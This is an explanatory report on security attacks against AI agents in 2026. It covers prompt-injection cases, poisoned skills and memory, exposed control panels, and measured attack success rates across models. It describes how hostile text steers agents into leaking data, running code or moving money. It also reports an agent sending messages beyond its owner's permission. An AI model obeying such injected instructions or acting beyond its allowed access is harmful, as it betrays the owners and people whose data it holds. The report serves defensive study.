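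AWS had received a similar complaint before Zenity's. In November 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that a toolkit for setting up AgentCore agents created roles with access across the whole account. AWS replied that such roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation. The warning helps only developers who read it and write a custom role. Everyone else keeps the default, which is a poor starting point because AgentCore is meant to run agents in production.

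### Alibaba Cloud: instructions from a trusted service

In early December 2026, a developer on the Chinese forum V2EX reported that Alibaba Cloud was sending instructions to his agent. He had been using the company's official command-line tool through the agent for about an hour when ordinary requests began to fail. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that some error responses contained a long block of English text addressed to the agent.

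The text included requests for the computer's login name, the developer's email address as recorded in his code, the public IP address and the location of the project's code. It also included requests for the agent's current task, instructions, limits and available tools. The developer noted that his cloud requests needed none of this.

Alibaba Cloud confirmed that the text was its own. It said the agent's frequent requests had triggered the responses as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, and that it would use the details only for security. According to The Hacker News, the company then promised to stop sending such prompts and to take countermeasures of this kind only when it had firm proof of abuse.

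This explanation does not fully account for what the developer saw. He got the same response to a single request if it contained the exact text the official tool uses to identify itself. His earlier heavy use might have flagged his setup. These details come from one person's machine, and one other forum user could not reproduce the behaviour, but the company's admission confirms the main point.

The developer did not supply the information, and The Hacker News found no evidence that any agent had done so, so this was an attempt to steer agents rather than a proven hijacking. It is still unusual among these cases because the sender was the legitimate provider of the service. The developer had checked that the connection carried a valid certificate, which confirms who sent a response but not whether an agent should obey it. An owner who treated only strangers' text as untrusted would have let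 this text through.

### Would narrower permissions have stopped these attacks?

The table compares the access that mattered most in each case with the likely effect of reducing it.

| Case | Kind of evidence | Access that mattered most | Likely effect of narrower access |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Demonstration | Wide reading, plus answers that could carry data out | An effective block on outward links and images stops the theft |
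| Cline | Real attack | Shell in a job that shared a cache with the release job | Removing the shell and write tools stops this route |
| Cursor and Supabase | Demonstration | Database key that bypassed the row rules | A key limited to ticket data protects the tokens |
| AgentCorruption | Demonstration | Default role covering all agents in the region | A role for one agent contains the damage |
| Alibaba Cloud | Attempt by the provider | Local settings, plus a way to send them out | A sandbox hides some of the details |

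Cline is the clearest case for least privilege. The agent's job was to read issues and respond to them. Khan recommended limiting it to reading files and using the few GitHub functions it needed for that job. A hostile issue title could still have produced a misleading reply, but the agent could not have tampered with the cache. The maintainers would have lost little, because the job was the same every time and they could have worked out the permissions in advance.

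The same is true of many agents on AgentCore, such as a support chatbot that never needs to start other agents. A narrow role would have kept the attacker from reaching the company's other agents, which account for most of the damage Zenity demonstrated. The attacker could still have hijacked the agent, stolen its credentials and used whatever access its job required, such as access to its users' conversations.

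Reviewing each agent's tools would not have been enough in either case. The AgentCore test agent needed only an ordinary tool for web requests, and its excess permissions came from a role that its developer might never have opened. Cline's agent reached publishing credentials it did not hold because two jobs shared a cache and tokens for test versions also worked for finished ones. Khan also recommended that Cline keep caches out of release jobs and publish test versions under a separate identity. Either change would have protected the finished releases even if the agent had kept its shell.

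EchoLeak is harder to prevent this way because employees use Copilot to search across their mail, files and chats, and the material they need changes with each question. A company could exclude its most sensitive folders, which would limit a theft, or keep outside email away from internal documents, which would block this route but also make Copilot less useful. Stopping data from leaving interferes less with Copilot's usefulness. Microsoft had tried this by removing links from answers, but such a filter has to catch every form a link can take. Preventing the program from contacting outside servers at all gives firmer protection than filtering the model's output.

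Narrower permissions help least against Alibaba Cloud's prompts. If the developer ran the agent in a sandbox with only one project and one set of cloud credentials, it would have less to report about him and his computer. But the prompt also included a request for the agent's task, instructions and tools, which are already in the text the model is processing. Restricting file access can't withhold them, and restricting outgoing connections could do so only if the address in the prompt didn't belong to a service the agent needed for its work.

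## What other ways are there into an agent with broad access?

An attacker who cannot get text in front of an agent may still get in through an open control panel, a flaw in the software around the model or a malicious add-on that the owner installs. These are old problems in computer security, and most have known remedies. They are more serious with agents because one break-in can give the attacker access to everything the owner has connected. With OpenClaw, that can include a mailbox, several chat accounts, saved keys and a shell.

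### Control panels open to the internet

An OpenClaw owner can manage the agent through a control panel, a web page that the gateway serves. Anyone who can open the page and get past its login, if it has one, can give the agent orders as the owner would.

MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, investigated four OpenClaw cases dated between 25 January and 3 February. In the earliest, a security researcher found hundreds of control panels exposed on the public internet. The researcher could read credentials for connected applications in OpenClaw's configuration file and use the chat window to make the agent run its skills. This gave the researcher administrator rights inside the container, a kind of sandbox, that held the agent. The researcher did not need to hide instructions in an email or a web page, because the owner gives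 the agent orders through the same chat window.

A container protects the rest of the machine unless an attacker breaks out of it, but it does not protect the credentials inside, which often work from any computer, as they did in AgentCorruption. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) notes that the panels store keys for several AI services, so a thief could run up charges on the owner's accounts without touching any files. Owners who run the agent outside a container risk much more. CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* observes that users often give OpenClaw wide access to the terminal and files, and sometimes administrator rights, because it runs on their own machine. Anyone who finds an open panel on such a machine can do nearly as much as someone sitting at the unlocked computer. If the agent could only read a calendar, the open panel would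 expose little else.

### Why the counts range from 21,000 to 135,000

Several companies scan the internet for reachable OpenClaw installations, and their totals differ widely. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* tracked a rise from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week at the end of January (eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* gives the exact figure for 31 January). In early February, SecurityScorecard counted 40,214 instances, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. CertiK's *OpenClaw Security Report* gives a total of more than 135,000, in 82 countries. By the end of March, Censys could confirm fewer than half as many, according to CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026).

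| Date in 2026 | Count | Unit | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Publicly reachable instances | eSecurity Planet |
| Early February | 28,663 | Internet addresses | Infosecurity Magazine |
| Early February | 40,214 | Instances at those addresses | Infosecurity Magazine |
| February peak | Over 135,000 | Exposed instances | CertiK |
| 31 March | 63,070 | Instances that answered a probe that day | CyberDesserts |

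Part of the difference is real growth, since OpenClaw was spreading fast in those weeks. Part of it comes from what was counted, because one internet address can host several instances. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* also points readers to a dashboard that updates every 15 minutes, so two articles written on the same day could quote different totals. A running total may also include machines that have since gone offline, whereas the March figure covers only machines that responded.

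These totals don't measure how many agents a stranger could have controlled, because a reachable panel may still require a login. SecurityScorecard tried to estimate this, but its published figures are hard to reconcile. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that 63% of the observed deployments were exploitable and that 12,812 instances were open to remote code execution, meaning an outsider could run commands on them. But 12,812 is 45% of the addresses and 32% of the instances, so it probably measures something different from the 63% figure. The scan also linked 549 exposed instances to earlier breaches. Some of those networks may already have been compromised, but the link does not show that attackers got in through OpenClaw.

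The reports also disagree about whether operators or OpenClaw's defaults left the panels open. eSecurity Planet writes that OpenClaw is designed to accept connections only from its own machine and that its documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for remote use, but that many operators exposed it anyway for convenience. SiliconANGLE writes that OpenClaw makes its panel available on every network connection unless the owner restricts it. A change between versions might explain some of the disagreement. Fort says in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that the project moved in January from open access by default to requiring pairing first, and SiliconANGLE reports that many exposed instances ran old versions.

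CyberDesserts credits the fall since February to public scrutiny, repeated warnings and changes by some operators. Most of the machines that remained in March also accepted remote logins, and about half ran a web server. An intruder who controls an agent with shell access on such a machine may be able to reach those services and their data.

### Forged user actions

An owner who keeps the control panel off the internet can still be attacked through their own browser. The best-documented example is CVE-2026-25253, a flaw in OpenClaw. The owner only had to open a link to a hostile web page. According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, the page could extract the gateway's access token and use it to connect with the owner's authority. Limiting the gateway to connections from the same machine did not help, because the owner's browser was on that machine.

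MITRE reports that the full attack took milliseconds. The attacker could switch off the confirmation prompts, leave the container and run commands directly on the host computer. An owner with both protections in place could still have lost control of the computer, because the stolen token also gave permission to change those settings. If changing them had required a separate credential, an attacker with the stolen token should have remained inside the container with the prompts still on. Amp, the coding agent that could edit its own settings file, had a similar weakness.

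Researchers at the company DepthFirst found the flaw, and OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.1.29 in late January, a few days before the details became public. Owners who did not update remained exposed, though the university knew of no confirmed widespread exploitation.

In July 2026, Manifold Security reported a related weakness in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. Another extension in the same browser could trigger the agent without the user asking for anything. Extensions normally have their own permissions, which the user accepts at installation, but one that can trigger an agent may be able to use the agent's permissions as well. This makes the agent a confused deputy again. The possible damage depends on which sites the user is logged in to and whether the agent asks before it acts. If the user is logged in to webmail, for example, the extension might get the agent to read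 or send mail from an account that the extension could not reach itself.

### Malicious skills

An attacker can get in through a malicious skill that the owner installs. This route overlaps with prompt injection because a skill contains text for the model to follow, but here the owner has chosen to trust the skill. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) explains that OpenClaw loads a skill's instructions into the model's input at the start of a session and treats them as a trusted source. MITRE adds that skills run with the agent's full privileges and can write to its memory without a sandbox. A weather skill therefore gets the same access as the agent, including the mailbox and shell if the owner has connected them.

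On 26 January, researchers demonstrated an attack using a poisoned skill on OpenClaw's public marketplace, then called ClawdHub. Hidden instructions in the skill could run any code on the user's system. They also exploited weaknesses in the marketplace's interface to make the skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads in an hour. MITRE's summary does not separate downloads by real users from any that the researchers may have generated themselves.

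Criminals were also using the marketplace, which became known as ClawHub. *OpenClaw Security Update* reports that the company Koi Security audited all 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones, or 12% of the catalogue. One coordinated campaign accounted for 335 of them, which shows how easily one group could publish malicious skills in bulk. The 12% figure is a poor guide to an owner's chance of installing a malicious skill, which depends on how often people downloaded each one.

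Suwansathit and colleagues describe a malicious skill that delivered its harmful program in two stages through the model's input, bypassing OpenClaw's checks on commands. Tighter rules on which commands the agent may run would not have caught it. Limits on the whole process, such as a container with no saved passwords and few permitted connections, would still reduce what the program could take.

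The marketplace scans skills before owners install them, but the scanning has worked only partly. Trail of Bits, a security company, got past ClawHub's detector of malicious skills and several other scanners. The scanner also flags legitimate skills by mistake. OpenClaw wrote in a spring 2026 post on its security work that its team had closed more than 700 moderation issues on ClawHub in a month, about 460 of them appeals from authors whose skills had been wrongly flagged. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported another batch of malicious skills in June, including two infostealers for Mac computers, which are programs that collect saved passwords and similar data. An infostealer may find years of logins on the owner's everyday laptop, but it would find very little on a separate machine with one limited account.

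### Ordinary flaws in the software

Most of the flaws researchers have reported in OpenClaw have little to do with how a language model reads text. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted 470 security advisories (formal reports of flaws) filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Of these, 121 concerned the gateway, the largest group, 119 concerned the connections to chat services, and 77 concerned the rules on which commands the agent may run. Only 11 concerned the text the model processes. This low count does not mean prompt injection is a minor risk, because an advisory normally describes a mistake that a programmer can correct.

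One recurring mistake was that some chat connections recognised approved people by details that users of the chat service could change, so a stranger could pass as someone on the owner's list. Another was that the command rules compared the text of a command with a list of permitted ones, although the same command can be written in many ways. Suwansathit and colleagues also found three flaws, none rated critical, that together let an attacker without a login run code on the host computer.

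The agent's access largely determines how serious such a flaw is. BeyondMachines' *Over 60 Security Vulnerabilities Resolved in AI Assistant OpenClaw* covers 67 flaws listed by CERT-Bund, the German government's computer emergency team. Because OpenClaw needs extensive system privileges, the worst of them could have let attackers take complete control of workstations and servers. OpenClaw's developers had fixed them all by version 2026.2.14.

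Steinberger, OpenClaw's developer, considers the raw advisory counts misleading. Between 10 January and 30 April, the project received 1,309 advisories, of which it published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. Of 109 reports marked critical, it published 14 and rejected the rest. Some of the rejected reports listed as flaws that the agent runs commands or that it can be misused by someone who already has the owner's token.

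Steinberger has a point, since the software is meant to run commands. But the project decides what counts as expected behaviour, and some of the rejected reports may matter to people who share an agent, even though OpenClaw is not designed for sharing. The 535 published advisories also average nearly five a day. Intense public attention explains some of that, and many were probably minor, but few owners can keep up with fixes at that pace.

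### The Trail of Bits audit

In September 2026, OpenClaw announced the results of an audit by Trail of Bits. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a machine-written summary of the announcement, lists 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, with 2 rated high in severity, 16 medium, 6 low and none critical. The auditors used AI tools to search for flaws, and human experts reviewed the findings.

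One recurring problem was that permissions did not carry over correctly when a request took several steps. Suppose a colleague is allowed to ask a shared agent questions but not to change files. If the agent starts a second process to answer a question, and that process does not inherit the colleague's limits, it may be able to change files despite the restriction.

The auditors also found that OpenClaw sometimes used several internal names for the same thing, so a rule attached to one name might not apply under another. Sometimes it checked one resource or action and then used a different one. Long-running processes could also keep access after the owner withdrew it. GCVE's *CVE-2026-53838* (2026) records a similar flaw from May, in which a device that reconnected to the gateway could regain more authority than the owner intended.

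OpenClaw versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33 (a long-term support release) fixed all the issues that needed action. Permission checks for long-running processes now need to account for changes made after the process started, so that withdrawing a permission takes effect immediately.

The lack of critical findings is encouraging after the 14 critical advisories published in the spring. However, the audit was not entirely independent. It was part of a programme, described in OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, in which security engineers help open-source projects find and fix flaws. OpenAI also supports OpenClaw and employs Steinberger. An audit of this kind mainly finds places where software violates its own security rules, so it is unlikely to flag an owner's decision to give the agent a full shell, which the rules allow. The new sandbox in OpenClaw 2.0, released in August, is off by default, according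 to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026).

### What users and developers report

Advisories mostly come from people who look for flaws. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) gives a view closer to everyday use. The researchers collected more than 25,000 posts from 13 OpenClaw-related Reddit forums. Two language models picked out 1,218 candidates, and human reviewers kept 162 that described a concrete security concern. The researchers also kept 180 of the 358 issues labelled as security-related in OpenClaw's GitHub repository.

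The reports contained 521 instances of 59 types of software weakness, classified using a standard list. Access problems were the largest group, at 35%. These included gateways without a proper login, permissive defaults and agents that went beyond what their owners had allowed. One user connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram and found that it had started sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Exposure of sensitive data made up 18%. Injection, which includes ordinary failures to check input as well as prompt injection, made up 17%. A further 12% were mostly unsafe skills, plugins and other software that runs with the agent's privileges.

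These percentages describe what people write about, and Akhond and colleagues are careful not to call them confirmed vulnerabilities. Reddit posts average about two weaknesses each and GitHub issues about one, so a long post listing everything wrong with OpenClaw adds more to the total than a precise bug report. Some posts repeat news, such as one about more than 900 exposed gateways, so the same event can be counted more than once. The ranking is still plausible, because access to the gateway was also the largest category in the advisories, which Suwansathit and colleagues drew from a different kind of source.

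The comments under the posts contained 543 suggestions for protection. The most common, at 27%, was to limit what the agent can access, for example with a GitHub token that can only propose changes to code. Isolating the agent from the rest of the computer came next, at 17%.

### Company-built agents

Agents from companies with formal security reviews can be vulnerable too, not just those like OpenClaw that began as one developer's experiment. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) report in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* that their team at IBM Research attacked two proprietary products in 2025, with permission, and found serious weaknesses in both.

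One product helped developers fix bugs reported on GitHub. As with Cline, an outsider could give the agent instructions by opening an issue, but here a developer had to tag the issue first. The agent could run only commands on an approved list, but some of those commands could start others that were not on it. The agent's container was also poorly isolated, so from inside it the testers could connect to an outside server and reach internal storage that held copies of other repositories using the assistant.

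The other product let customers build their own chat agents, and the testers did not need to influence a model to attack it. Customers could write custom tools, and a debugging screen ran the code directly on the company's servers. Customers were supposed to be able to run code there, but that code had too much access. The container allowed unrestricted outgoing connections and held certificates and the addresses of internal services. Files also persisted between sessions, so one customer might have been able to read another's files.

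One team's tests of two products cannot establish how common such weaknesses are, and the testers worked faster because they had access to the GitHub assistant's source code. The developers' explanations are still informative. The assistant's team argued that a developer who tagged an issue had consented to everything the agent then did, even though an attacker could hide text in an issue where a human reader would not see it. The developers had also relied on their existing cloud security to detect suspicious activity, but it raised no alarm because the agents' actions came from the company's own trusted services.

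## How often do attacks on such agents succeed?

Testers measure how often attacks succeed with the attack success rate, the share of test attacks in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. In tests from 2026, it ranges from 0% to 100%, even for a single model. The rate depends on the model, how the attack reaches the agent, how many attempts the attacker gets and what the testers count as success. The newest models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic resist far more attacks than models from early 2026 did, but some other developers' models have barely improved.

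### Live tests on OpenClaw

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) attacked a real OpenClaw installation on a rented server. They connected it to test accounts on WhatsApp, Slack, Telegram and Gmail, a folder of simulated private files and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. The attacks had five goals, including forwarding a summary of private mail, sending cryptocurrency and switching off the firewall. They ran the same 169 attacks against each of five models.

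The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the hostile text influenced the agent and the agent achieved the attacker's goal. A language model judged each result, and the researchers also checked for sent mail, transactions or changed settings where an attack should have left such traces.

| Route (number of attacks) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
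|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat (15) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email (50) | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local documents (50) | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Links to code repositories (4) | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Online tutorial (50) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All attacks (169) | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

Group chat attacks always worked, largely because OpenClaw gave messages from group members the same label as the owner's requests. The attacker's messages got that label even though the attacker's account had never paired with the agent and could not message it privately. OpenClaw did label tool output as tool output, but training a model to trust users more than tool output would not help here, because the software presents the attacker as a user.

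The overall rates depend heavily on how many attacks the researchers included for each route. Opus 4.6 failed in 18 cases, 17 of them among the 19 attacks through group chats and repository links. If each of the five routes counted equally, its rate would be about 30% instead of 10.7%. The email row is the most relevant for an owner who connects only a mailbox, and the first row for one who adds the agent to a group chat.

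The researchers did not repeat the runs, so the smaller differences between models may be due to chance. Four repository links are also too few for a precise estimate.

Zhao and colleagues then added a filter for incoming text and a set of rules that allowed each tool call, blocked it or held it for human review. When they reran the attacks on GPT-5.3-Codex, none succeeded. On separate ordinary tasks, the rules held or blocked only 9 of 899 tool calls. The result is promising, but the researchers had written seven of the rules for this set-up and did not test other models with them. They warn that more rules for sensitive resources could cause more interruptions.

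### Attacks on memory and skills

*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an attacker has changed the files that OpenClaw loads in every session. OpenClaw ran on a Mac mini with live access to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and the computer's files. The 12 scenarios covered leaks of private data and actions that are hard to undo, such as making payments or deleting files.

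The researchers first ran each scenario with clean files. They then altered either the agent's memory, its skills, or the files that describe its role and owner. Each model faced 88 cases, and the rates are averages over five runs.

| Model | Clean files | Altered skills | Altered role or owner files | Altered memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 55.4% | 33.1% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 57.7% | 63.1% | 80.8% |
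| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 88.5% | 85.4% | 89.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 71.5% | 75.4% | 83.3% |

The average attack success rate across the four models rose from 24.6% with clean files to between 64% and 74%, depending on what the researchers altered. Opus 4.6 was again the most resistant, but its rate more than tripled.

In the first stage of a memory attack, the attacker gets the agent to save a false note. The four models saved these notes in 87.5% to 100% of attempts, perhaps because a false note can look like an ordinary preference.

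These rates assume that the attacker can already get a message to the agent or persuade the owner to install a skill. For skills, installation itself counted as a successful first stage. An outsider's chance of completing the whole attack is therefore lower. However, the test may understate the danger in another respect, because the researchers counted it as a successful defence if the agent stopped to ask for confirmation, and a real owner might have clicked "yes".

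The researchers also tried several defences. The best on Sonnet 4.5 was a skill that made the agent go through a safety checklist before acting. It cut the success rate of memory attacks from 89.2% to 17.5%, but attacks through skills still worked 63.8% of the time, because code in a skill can run without the model examining it.

Another defence instructed the agent to wait for the owner's approval before changing its memory or role files. Hostile changes fell from 87% to 5% on average, but legitimate changes also fell, from 100% to about 6%. In daily use, an owner could approve the legitimate changes but would have to answer more prompts.

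### The same model in different software

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests OpenClaw and five products that Chinese companies based on it. Its 205 test cases cover 13 kinds of attack, including looking around a system, stealing passwords and disrupting a business.

The researchers ran the same model, Kimi K2.5, in both OpenClaw and KimiClaw, a version from the model's own developer. Attacks that spread from one computer to others on the network succeeded 8.33% of the time in OpenClaw and 66.67% of the time in KimiClaw. KimiClaw did worse even though its web interface blocks messages containing certain sensitive terms. The researchers think the likely causes are KimiClaw's more capable tools, greater persistence in multi-step tasks and looser controls while the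 agent runs.

Reconnaissance attacks, which only gather information, such as by listing accounts or finding sensitive files, succeeded more than 65% of the time on average. OpenClaw with GPT-5.4-Mini allowed 71.4% of these attacks but none of the attempts to send data out. An administrator might make many of the same requests for information for good reasons, so a model that refused them all would be much less useful.

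The 205 cases are divided into 13 categories, an average of about 16 each, so some categories must have fewer. Credential-theft attacks on one product, QClaw, succeeded 85.71% of the time, which is the rate that six successes in seven cases would give. With only seven cases, one different result would change the rate by about 14 percentage points. Many of the cases also seem to be requests made directly to the agent and presented as debugging or maintenance, so the rates are weaker evidence of how often hostile text hidden in an email would succeed.

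### What developers report about newer models

The main models in these tests date from early 2026 or before, and developers' own tests show large improvements since then. One of the most widely used tests is Agent Red Teaming (ART), run by the security firm Gray Swan. *Prompt Injection Robustness* summarizes Anthropic's April 2026 system card, a developer's report on a new model and its safety tests. According to the summary, a single ART attack succeeded about 18% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 14% against Sonnet 4.6, but only 0.1% against Mythos Preview. The rate for Mythos Preview was still close to zero after 100 attempts.

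Attackers who adapted their attacks on coding agents had a success rate of 2.09% against Opus 4.8 and 0.41% against Fable 5, with 200 attempts per scenario. These figures come from Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed Anthropic's card from June.

Newer models have not always resisted attacks better, however. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards against misuse. Despite its record on Gray Swan's test, it scored between two older models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on the coding and computer-use tests that Anthropic reported. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5, one of its smaller models, resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6.

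OpenAI's results follow the same pattern. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of automated attacks sent directly in a chat, but more often when the attacks arrived through tools and outside content. These indirect attacks matter more for an agent that reads email. OpenAI later described GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol.

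Developers benefit from good results, and they choose which tests to publish. ART is better protected against this bias than most tests because Gray Swan keeps most of the attacks private, so developers can't easily train on them. Zhao and colleagues point out that outsiders therefore can't inspect or rerun the full test.

All of these figures are for models that predate those of November 2026. A security vendor provides a figure for one of the November models, Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

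### A vendor's test of recent models

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests 22 models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor, which sells security services for companies that use AI, took the tasks from an existing benchmark and added attacks based on ones its researchers had found in real products. The attackers' goals include stealing data and installing ransomware.

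Attacks succeeded least often against Gemini 4 Carbon (2.4%), followed by Gemini 4 Argon (4.3%), GPT-6 Astra (7.6%) and Claude Fable 5.2 (10.0%). They succeeded most often against Grok 4.5 (91.4%). The margins of error for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 are about four percentage points each, so the test does not show which of the two is safer.

Because every model faced the same test, the results also show how successive models from one developer compare.

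| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Change larger than the margin of error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4.5: 91.4% | Grok 4.7: 33.3% | Yes, lower |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 33.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 7.6% | Yes, lower |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1: 38.6% | Muse Wonder: 15.2% | Yes, lower |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max: 36.2% | Qwen3.8-Max: 30.5% | No |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2: 39.0% | GLM-5.3: 37.1% | No |
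| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3: 31.4% | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 50.0% | Yes, higher |

The drop for OpenAI fits the company's own description of GPT-6 Astra. The rise for Moonshot AI shows that a newer model isn't always harder to hijack. Switching to a cheaper or newer model can make an agent much easier to attack, even if its permissions stay the same.

PromptArmor advertises that its attacks succeed more often than those in other benchmarks. That makes the test useful for comparing strong models, since a test cannot rank models that all score zero, but its rates probably overstate how often a typical attack would work. No attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios that The Decoder reported on, but its rate here is 10.0%.

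### Why rates from different tests do not compare

Claude Opus 4.6 appears in several of these tests. VentureBeat reported additional figures from its system card, published in February 2026.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.6 | Conditions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
| LivePI | Email | 2% |
| *Your Agent, Their Asset* | Clean files | 10.0% |
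| System card | Graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% |
| *Your Agent, Their Asset* | Altered memory | 44.2% |
| System card | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| System card | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, without safeguards | 78.6% |
| LivePI | Group chat | 100% |

Much of this range is explained by which tools the agent has and how the attack reaches it. A restricted coding environment gives an attacker few ways to reach the model and few harmful actions to trigger. An agent that operates a graphical interface sees whatever is on the screen and can click on almost anything.

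The tests also define success differently. LivePI counted an attack as successful if the agent completed the attacker's goal. *Your Agent, Their Asset* also required the agent to do so without asking the owner first. In the 205-case evaluation, listing the accounts on a computer could count as a successful attack, even though no data had left the machine.

Success rates also depend on whether the attacker can adapt. In a fixed attack, testers use the same prewritten text on every model. An adaptive attacker sees what fails and tries something else, as a determined criminal would. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that attacks on Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, succeeded 13% of the time when the attacker had 150 queries and 34% at the largest budget. PromptArmor's figure of 4.3% for the same model would make it look much safer to an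 owner.

Tests of defences have similar problems. Geng, Yin and colleagues (*PIArena*, 2026) note that researchers have no common platform for testing defences, and that many defences that first looked effective were less robust against other attacks and data. A low attack success rate is therefore most informative when the test includes attackers who know about the defence and try to work around it.

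### What happens when an attacker tries again

An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99^100), but only if the attempts are independent. Real attempts are not, mainly because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose a test has 100 tasks and the average success rate for one attempt is 1%. If the attack always works on one task and never on the other 99, 100 attempts on every task still break only that one, so the share of tasks broken stays at 1%. If the attack works 10% of the time on ten tasks and never on the rest, 100 attempts on every task will almost certainly break all ten, and the share rises to 10%.

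The figures for Opus 4.6 show this effect. A single attempt through the graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, eight would have raised the success rate to 79%, and 200 would have made success virtually certain. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so every attempt failed in about a fifth of the cases.

Some set-ups may resist an attack however often someone repeats it, but an owner can learn little from one attempt about which set-ups those are.

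An attacker also doesn't need to make all the attempts on the victim's agent. OpenClaw is free, so anyone can run it with the same model as the victim, test emails on that copy and send only one that works. The attack might still fail if the victim's settings, memory or tools differ, but a success rate measured over 200 attempts can be relevant even if the victim receives only one email.

The same dependence exists across owners. If thousands of people run similar agents on one model, an email that hijacks one agent may hijack many. A low average success rate could then mean long periods without a successful attack, followed by one that works on almost all of these agents.

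### When more training examples help less

Developers often use successful attacks to train a model to resist new ones. But in an experiment from universities in Canada, China and Sweden, which Zorz reported on in November 2026, training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

The researchers used two automated tools to attack the same small model on 560 practice tasks. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three attacks neither had seen. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 47.5% of tasks and the other copy in 27.5%.

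This is probably because an attack tool tends to keep using a trick that works. The larger collection may have contained thousands of rewordings of a few tricks, so the model learned to resist those and little else. The tools had checks meant to ensure variety, but these measured differences in wording.

The percentages represent 19 and 11 hijacked tasks out of only 40, which the researchers chose because simple attacks had already worked on them. The larger collection also gave the weaker result in three of the researchers' four set-ups, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But the experiment compares two trained models, so it does not show that training made a model worse than no training. Large developers may also collect more varied attacks than these tools did.

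The same researchers built a system that rewards an attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Ready-made attacks then worked less than 0.5% of the time on a public benchmark. Attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 attempts still succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The agent also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before the training, so it was not resisting attacks simply by refusing to work.

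### Attacks outside the laboratory

In July 2026, *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reported that the security company Proofpoint had seen closed criminal forums move from discussing prompt injection in theory to selling tools and services for it. According to Cybersecurity Dive, sellers offered hostile prompts for PDFs, emails, web pages and calendar invitations at $150 a month. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) also describes criminals developing such tools.

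An advertisement shows that the seller expects to find buyers, but it does not show that the product works, because sellers of criminal software have an incentive to exaggerate. Still, a low monthly price lets more people attempt attacks, since they may no longer need the skill to write an injection themselves.

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* documents public web pages that contain hostile instructions for agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* covers a report by the security company ESET, which found tens of thousands of suspicious AI tools and thousands of clearly malicious ones in the first half of 2026. These reports cover what attackers have published. Estimating a success rate would also require knowing how many agents read the pages or loaded the tools, and what those agents did next.

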